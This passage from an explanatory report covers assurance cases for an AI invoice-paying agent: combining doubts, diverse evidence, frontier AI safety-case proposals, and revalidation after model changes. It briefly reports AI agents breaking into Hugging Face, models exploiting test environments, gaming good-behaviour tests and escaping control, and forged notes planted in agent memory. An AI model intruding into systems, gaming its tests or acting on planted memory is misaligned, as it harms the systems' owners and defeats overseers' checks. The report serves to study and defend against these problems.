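Forgery aside, the assessors might put these numbers on their main doubts about Claims 1 and 2: a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, 3% that a route around the kernel remains, 1% that the build is not what it seems, and 10% that the tests were unrepresentative. Both claims hold only if none of these is true. The chance that at least one is true is at most their sum, 16%, whatever the dependence between them. If they overlap, the chance is lower, because the sum counts the overlap more than once.

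If the four problems are independent, the total is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 15.3%. If the other three occur only when the tests are also unrepresentative, the total is 10%. So when every claim has to hold, dependence changes the total only moderately. The sum also helps in deciding where to direct effort. Halving the doubt about the tests lowers the sum to 11%, while removing all doubt about the build lowers it only to 15%.

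Dependence matters far more when two lines of evidence support the same claim. Suppose shadow running and a later audit of live payments each leave a 5% doubt about the error rate. If they are independent, both are misleading only 0.25% of the time. But if both rely on the same purchase-order records, errors in those records can make both misleading at once, up to 5% of the time. At 5%, the audit would not have reduced the doubt left by shadow running.

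Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding doubts, or multiplying confidences, at every step of a case. They no longer recommend either for general use, because in a large case the confidence in the top claim always comes out very low, almost regardless of how good the argument is. They now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim above them:

| How the subclaims work | Calculation | Example |
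|---|---|---|
| All must hold together | Add the doubts | 2%, 3%, 1% and 10% give at most 16% |
| Independent lines support one claim | Multiply the doubts | 5% and 5% give 0.25% |
| Lines overlap heavily | Keep the smaller doubt | 5% and 5% give 5% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, give 90.5% |

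Each step also has a *sideclaim*, a condition for the reasoning to be valid, such as that two lines of evidence are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence calculated for the step by their confidence in its sideclaim. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence and a program that analyses the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but 90% confidence in the sideclaim lowers this to about 89.5%.

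That is lower than the figure for testing alone, and it seems too low if only independence is in doubt. An assessor who relies on the stronger line of evidence when the two aren't independent would get 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The lower figure makes sense if a false sideclaim would leave the argument with no support.

These calculations belong to *Assurance 2.0*, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed over several years. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound. They then look for defeaters and either answer each one or accept it as a doubt that poses negligible risk. They do the calculations last. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for plain-language arguments in which the subclaims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Assessors can stop when the argument is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion.

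Some researchers would leave out the numbers because they give a false impression of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss one disaster on each side of this argument. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers worried about how its seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. For the invoice agent, the figure of 16% isn't precise enough to distinguish from 15%, and is useful mainly for finding the largest doubt and seeing how much a change of opinion would matter.

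### When more evidence lowers confidence

Combining a proof with tests is an old idea. The British defence standard 00-55 suggested supporting a safety claim with one argument from logical proof and another from statistical testing. The usual justification, as Bloomfield and Littlewood describe it in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, is that two arguments give more confidence than one. In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007), Littlewood and Wright worked out when a second argument does increase confidence.

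In their model, a system must fail less than once in 1,000 uses. It passes all 4,602 tests, and somebody verifies it against its specification. The specification may be wrong, and so may the *oracle*, the person or program that judges whether each test result is correct. A mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely, since people often write both from the same understanding of the job.

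In one example, the specification and the oracle are each assumed to be 80% likely to be right, with a moderate link between them. The remaining doubt is 12% after verification alone, 7.4% after testing alone and 6.2% after both. Multiplying the first two figures would give 0.9%, about a seventh of the correct figure. In a more favourable example, the second line of evidence reduces the doubt to a third of its previous level.

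The final doubt can depend greatly on how errors in the specification and the oracle are linked. In another calculation, Littlewood and Wright assume a 20% chance that the specification is wrong, and that verification never errs when the specification is right. The final doubt is 0.02% if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

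When the link is very strong, a successful verification can even lower confidence. A simpler example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 2,000 payment kernels, half of them faulty, and each kernel's owner derives both the specification and the test answers from its own payment policy. For 200 of these kernels, also half faulty, the policy is so muddled that any kernel will satisfy it.

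| | Sound kernels left | Faulty kernels left | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| After tests, which pass every sound kernel and, under a clear policy, 1% of faulty ones | 1,000 | 109 | 9.8% |
| After a proof attempt, which under a clear policy succeeds for 60% of sound kernels and no faulty ones | 640 | 100 | 13.5% |

Among kernels with a clear policy, the proof attempt removes the last 9 faulty ones but also 360 sound ones, because proofs are hard and engineers often fail to complete them. When the policy is muddled, the proof always succeeds. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the policy is muddled, and if it is, the tests were worthless too.

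Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems, but the remedy takes little effort. The invoice company should check its specification for properties that hold only because their conditions are never met, and have somebody who didn't write the specification work out the test answers from contracts and deliveries.

### Safety cases for AI, 2024 to 2026

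Developers of the most capable models began discussing safety cases seriously in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to build or release. The proposal did not cover companies that build products on top of the models, so it would not have applied to the invoice agent. Anthropic published sketches of possible safety cases the same year. It thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, and expected a full safety case to be hundreds of pages long.

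*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case about criminals using a model for cyberattacks. One piece of evidence was meant to show that monitoring would detect every novel attack within a day, but a defeater remained. For the sake of the exercise, the researchers assumed that monitoring would still detect every attack, though sometimes late, and treated the remaining doubt as minor. They also found that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

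*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the individual lowest-level claims in the argument, especially those about the future, and harder still for a whole case. For example, if 20 claims all have to hold and the total doubt may be at most 5%, the average doubt per claim can be only 0.25%. The researchers add that an argument that supports the same claim in several different ways might do better.

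OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement-learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

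The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover this kind of training but not deployment. Under them, developers should penalise models for exploiting flaws in their test environments and set a level of test awareness that blocks further progress. Live monitoring should be able to pause a run automatically, and transcripts should be stored where nobody can overwrite them. Most of these measures are controls or sources of evidence, and a safety case would also have to explain why they are sufficient.

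By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it cannot yet count on the model to behave as intended. As models gain wider access, safety depends more on their own behaviour and the controls around them. A safety case written for a sandboxed training run would therefore not justify releasing the model, even if the model had not changed.

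Chen's procedure for approving rules for groups of agents is narrower. Each approval is provisional and comes with a list of remaining risks and monitoring duties, which makes it easier to check than a claim that a model is safe in general.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes the most direct criticism. Westover opposes a policy that would require a company to halt development unless it could convince outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control. Westover has two main objections. The first is that harm can occur before deployment, for instance if thieves steal the model or the recipe for making it. The second is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Westover argues that safety cases would therefore rest on unprincipled judgement, and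 that commercial pressure would turn them into a rubber stamp for continued development.

Companies report their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but Cotra points out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. This is a reason to take the second objection seriously, and it is an undercutting defeater for almost any claim about a powerful model's intentions. It matters much less for the invoice agent, because clerks can count its wrong payments and the kernel limits their cost whatever the model intends.

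### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Assurance cases can also fail for reasons other than commercial pressure. On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger of fuel leaking close to a very hot pipe.

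Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly.

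The Nimrod's flying record was evidence of safety, but it could not show that a rare, catastrophic fire would never happen. The invoice company could make the same mistake by treating two good months as an answer to the forgery defeater.

Assurance 2.0 makes the search for defeaters part of the method, to counter this bias. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes *counterclaims* and *counter-cases*, in which someone makes the best argument for the opposite conclusion. For the invoice agent, the counter-case might begin with the claim that a forger will take £100,000 within a year. Its author would quickly notice that few of the 300 attempts had targeted payments the kernel allows.

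Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would look for risks instead of reasons for reassurance. The new name would be easy to adopt, but it would probably change little without new incentives. Setting the acceptance conditions in advance, as in the plan for staged release, is likely to help more.

None of these remedies works if the critic has no power. QinetiQ's role should have prevented the failure but didn't. The author of a counter-case needs time, access to the evidence and a manager who does not lose money if the launch is late. Someone other than the author of the case should make the decision, and should see the open defeaters on the first page.

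### Accepting, limiting or refusing deployment

The owner now has to decide what to do with an incomplete case. How much doubt is tolerable depends on the loss if the claim is false. A 3% chance of a route around the kernel matters little if the bank account it protects holds £5,000. If the account holds £400,000 and an attacker could empty it, the expected loss is £12,000. The company can reduce this without further review by moving most of the money to an account that the agent's systems cannot reach.

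| Decision | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| Accept | Every claim that the decision needs has evidence, every serious defeater has an answer, and the owner can bear the loss if the largest remaining doubt proves correct |
| Limit | A defeater is open, but a restriction that doesn't depend on the disputed claim keeps the possible loss acceptable |
| Refuse | A defeater is open and nothing limits the loss, the evidence contradicts a necessary claim, or nobody can stop the agent in time |

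Some industries leave less room for judgement. In British nuclear power, according to Littlewood and Wright, any failure during testing would be unacceptable, whatever the statistics implied. The invoice company can allow 1 wrong order in 4,742 because an ordinary error costs about £250. It should be as strict as the nuclear industry about errors in payments over £10,000.

On the evidence of 15 January, the company should not hand over half the invoices. A single member of staff can still add a fraudster to the list, and the tests say little about a determined forger. Refusing outright would be excessive, though, because a restriction can deal with both problems:

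1. The supplier adds a rule to the kernel, with a new proof, that payments without a clerk's approval may total at most £1,000 a day. A clerk approves everything else.
2. Claim 3 then holds for unapproved payments without further testing, provided that somebody notices a fraud within a day. A false account on the list could draw up to £7,000 in unapproved payments before the weekly check, instead of £700,000.
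3. When the new software requires two people for each change to the list, the company closes the defeater to Claim 1.6, after a test that one person can no longer make a change alone.
4. To raise the £1,000 limit, the company first chooses a limit on what a forger can take, then completes the number of clean attempts that goes with it. For £10,000 that is about 2,840, from testers who adapt their attacks.

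The owner signs this decision, with an expiry date and a list of the changes that would void it. If the testers succeed even once on the way to 2,840, the £1,000 limit stays, and the company has to repair the weakness and plan a new test.

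## Keeping the evidence valid when the system changes

The owner of the invoice agent signs a deployment decision that lists the changes that would void it. The company needs this list because each piece of evidence applies to one version of the system in one setting, and agent systems change often. For example, someone edits the prompt, the company approves a new supplier, or the provider withdraws the model. Repeating every test after every change would cost more than the agent saves, so the company must determine which evidence each change affects.

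### What each change does to the evidence

In the table, "partial" means some of the evidence still holds and the company has to repeat the rest. "Void" means the evidence supports no claim about the changed system until the company repeats the work. The attestation is the laboratory's report on kernel 2.3.

| Change | Proof | Source assurance | Security review | Behavioural evaluation | Adversarial testing | Outcome data | Third-party attestation |
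|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Stands | Partial | Partial | Void | Void | Partial | Stands |
| Edited prompt | Stands | Partial | Stands | Void | Void | Partial | Stands |
| Added tool | Stands | Partial | Void for routes to the money | Void | Void | Partial | Stands |
| Changed approved list | Stands | Partial | Stands | Partial | Stands | Partial | Stands |
| New kernel code | Void | Partial | Partial | Stands | Partial | Partial | Void |
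| New compiler or operating system | Stands | Partial | Partial | Stands | Stands | Partial | Partial |
| Ten times the volume | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

Source assurance stays only partly valid after any change, because every change alters an entry in the bill of materials. Outcome data also stays partly valid, because old records still support claims about the parts that did not change.

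**Replacing the model invalidates the behavioural results but not the proof.** The proof holds whatever requests the model makes, so it also holds for the new model. The behavioural results describe what the old model did, and a replacement that is better on average may still misread invoices that the old model handled correctly. The company can reuse the test invoices and their correct answers, but it has to run the tests again. Editing the prompt has the same effect as replacing the model, because even a small change in wording can matter a great deal, as Chen found.

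**A new tool can break complete mediation even if the kernel doesn't change.** Suppose the company gives the agent a tool for ordering office supplies, and the shop's website has a company card on file. The agent can now spend money without going through the kernel. The kernel's code, hash and proof haven't changed, but the claim that every payment goes through it is now false. The company has to repeat its search for payment routes that bypass the kernel before it switches the tool on.

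**A tenfold increase in payment volume weakens the evidence in every column, even if the software stays the same.** At 2,000 payments a day averaging £250, the agent would reach the £100,000 daily limit after about 400 payments. If the company raises the limit to £1 million, it has to run the proof again, unless the theorem already covers any value of the limit. The effects on forgery and ordinary errors are larger. Without a tighter limit on unapproved payments, a forger could take ten times as much in a day, and the number of forgery attempts that must all fail in testing to show that his average gain is below £1,000 rises from about 29,800 to about 299,400. Ordinary errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would cost £500 a day instead of £50. Bringing that back to £50 would require an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and the owner would need 29,956 payments without an error to show it.

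### When the provider retires the model

Suppose that by June the company has dealt with both open defeaters in its assurance case. Its testers have made 2,840 attempts without success, and the kernel now lets the agent pay up to £10,000 a day without a clerk's approval. The provider then announces that it will withdraw the model in 90 days.

The company picks a replacement model and keeps the prompt unchanged. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, rates changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest kind of update and recommends testing each change separately first. The company also lowers the limit on unapproved payments to £1,000 a day before the new model makes any live payment, and at that limit the claim about forgery needs no further tests.

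| Step | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the stored invoices | 4,742 orders, with at most 1 wrong | 2 days |
| Reduced red-team test | 300 attempts at payments the kernel allows, with no success | 10 working days, or 14 days in all |
| Small live share | 600 payments, each approved by a clerk | 30 days |
| **Total** | | **46 days** |

The replay is quick because the clerks worked out the right answers during the 24 days of shadow running. They now recheck only the orders that the grader flags. A pass supports the claim of fewer than 1 wrong payment in 1,000 only if this month's invoices still resemble the stored ones. The company should also count how many replacements it tries, because each extra one is another chance to pass by luck.

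The red-team testers start with the attacks that came closest to fooling the old model and then adapt them. Even if all 300 attempts fail, a forger's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries could be 63%. That would allow a limit of at most about £1,580 on unapproved payments, so the company leaves it at £1,000. Getting back to £10,000 takes another 2,540 attempts, all of which must fail. At 30 attempts a day, that is about 85 working days, or seventeen weeks.

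The new model then handles 20 invoices a day for 30 days, and the old model handles the rest. As in the first release, this stage tests the connection to the kernel and the bank, not the error rate.

If the provider had given only 30 days' notice, clerks would have had to cover the gap, or the company could have looked for another host. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that AWS listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own service. But changing hosts also changes the system. Microsoft's cloud service, for example, adds content filters that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the company should replay its invoices on the new host too.

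Last, the company notifies its assessors. The laboratory's report stays valid because it excludes the model, but the laboratory should confirm this in writing. The insurer accepted an assurance case whose claims about errors and forgery relied on the old model, so it should receive notice before the first live payment and the results afterwards.

### How certification schemes handle change

Common Criteria has detailed rules for products that change after certification. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which comes from the scheme's development board, sets out three procedures:

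| Procedure | When it applies | Who does the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | The change has a minor effect on the evidence | The developer analyses and tests the change, and the certifying authority reviews the analysis | The old certificate also covers the new version |
| Re-evaluation | The change has a major effect | An independent evaluator, who reuses earlier results that still apply | A new certificate |
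| Re-assessment | The product is the same, but attacks have improved | The laboratory that did the first evaluation | An updated judgement of how well the product resists attack |

To decide between maintenance and re-evaluation, the developer describes each change and checks whether it affects each item of evidence, much as in the invoice agent's table. The size of a change is a poor guide. Deleting the one line that checks the payee would have serious consequences, while reformatting every file would have none. CCDB warns that a bug fix can be either minor or major.

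Small changes can also add up. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to compare each new version with the originally certified version as well as the previous one. The invoice company should do the same with its prompt. If each of ten edits raises the error rate by 0.01 percentage points, a test of 4,742 orders won't reliably detect any single increase, but the total increase of 0.1 points equals the owner's whole allowance.

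The 2021 rules generally allow a certificate to be maintained for two years after certification, and IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance* states that approved maintenance does not change the expiry date. According to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), Sweden's certification body now follows a February 2024 version of the rules, so a company should check the current time limit with its own authority.

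Evidence can also become outdated even if the product does not change. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) treats a certificate as technically valid only on the day of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will improve. The usual five-year validity period is an administrative convenience. A successful re-assessment extends that period if the report is public. If the product fails re-assessment and its sponsor keeps the report private, the certificate moves to the archive, so a sponsor cannot keep a certificate active by hiding a bad result.

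The invoice company could set expiry dates on the same principle. Its red-team results might expire after six months and its security review after a year, since both depend on what attackers can do. The proof needs no expiry date, but the company should recheck it whenever someone finds a fault in the proof checker.

Certificates for management systems, such as ISO/IEC 42001, rely on *surveillance audits*. Full audits happen every three years, and in the years between, an auditor checks parts of the management system, including how the organisation has handled changes. These checks can show that the supplier follows its procedure for approving a new model, but the auditor doesn't retest the agent.

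Yearly audits are infrequent compared with model releases. The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models on an index built from more than 50 benchmarks. From February 2024 to June 2026, seventeen models took the lead in turn, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead changes about seven times between audits. Seven weeks is also barely longer than the 46 days of retesting, so a company that always wanted the leading model would be retesting almost all the time.

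The company doesn't have to switch to every new release. Cohere, for example, offered the March 2024 version of its Command R model until September 2025. Epoch AI also counts gains too small to be statistically significant. Yearly audits can work for the kernel and the company's procedures, as long as the company runs its own tests again each time it changes models.

The law is vague about which changes call for new evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a new public report for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. EU rules use similar terms, and Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's computing-power threshold applies mainly to further training. Six of the nine developers they studied document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but practice is weaker for smaller updates.

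Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring a full re-evaluation after a large change in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and a logged notice after any change to parts such as filters or hidden instructions. They concede that developers could tune their models to the tests that measure drift. The invoice company can write the last of these requirements into its contract without waiting for a law.

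### Changes without a release

A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall use the term *silent update* for a change that a provider makes to a system's behaviour without disclosing it. The provider may have retrained the model, edited its own hidden instructions, adjusted a safety filter or started sending some requests to a different model.

None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. One researcher scored the developers from public documents and ordinary access, and the other checked the evidence. One obstacle is that some model names are *aliases*, which point to whichever version the provider currently prefers. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine developers document names for fixed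 versions, and the invoice company should use one. A fixed name doesn't guarantee that the filters and hidden instructions stay the same.

Even a change in output format can cause failures. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Much of that drop came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. A similar change could stop the invoice software from recognising a tool call. The paper recommends *compatibility gates*, which block a new model until it passes the company's tests. A gate works for announced versions, but a company can detect a silent update only after its agent has started using the changed model.

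*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that ordinary alarms won't reveal the change either, because they count software errors and the model still returns answers. It recommends tracking the length of answers, their similarity to earlier ones and measures of quality.

A more sensitive check uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over more than four months, at an estimated cost of $0.14 a year per model. The checks found 37 suspected changes in 29 models. Thirty-four of the changes affected models whose weights are public, so public weights don't guarantee a stable service. The changes remain suspected because the two providers whose replies the paper reports declined to give details.

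Many services don't reveal these probabilities, so the invoice company also relies on its fifty daily test invoices. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this kind of check as a statistical test that can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Suppose normal variation alters 2% of the answers, an average of one a day. If the alarm goes off at five or more altered answers, a false alarm will occur about once in ten months. An unannounced update that raises the share to 10% has a 57% chance of setting off the alarm on the first morning and a 92% chance within three mornings. An update that raises it only to 3% would take about two months to set off the alarm, on average.

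These checks can show that the model has changed, but fifty invoices are far too few to show whether it now makes more errors, so the company should replay all 4,742 after an alarm. It should also check that its contract permits such tests, because six of the nine developers have terms that prohibit benchmarking or might be read as prohibiting it.

An agent's memory can also change it. Some agents keep notes between tasks, such as "this supplier bills delivery separately". After six months, the model may be reading pages of notes that were not there during the tests, possibly including a line that a forger planted. Quality can also fall as prompts grow longer, which *Evaluation Blindness* lists among the causes of drift. Chen's game shows how experience can undo a safeguard even when the model and the rule stay the same. When the rule didn't name the agent that would bear the loss, a poorest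 agent was eliminated in 22% of single-round games but 65% of three-round games, as the agents inferred the rule from earlier eliminations.

The company can cap the size of the memory, store a hash of each version and alert a clerk when a note mentions account numbers or approvals. Once a month, it can replay the test invoices twice, once with a copy of the current memory and once with an empty one. If the results differ, it should restore the last version that passed.

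Finally, the invoices may change. At the earlier error rates of 0.02% for clean electronic invoices and 0.3% for scanned ones, the overall rate reaches the owner's limit of 0.1% when the share of clean invoices falls to about 71%. A program that counts document types can raise an alarm when that share falls to 80%, where the expected error rate is 0.076%. It should also flag layouts and suppliers that were not in the test set, because the two error rates may not apply to them.

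The company can set any of these alarms to lower the limit on unapproved payments to £1,000 a day, which caps the possible loss while someone finds out what changed.
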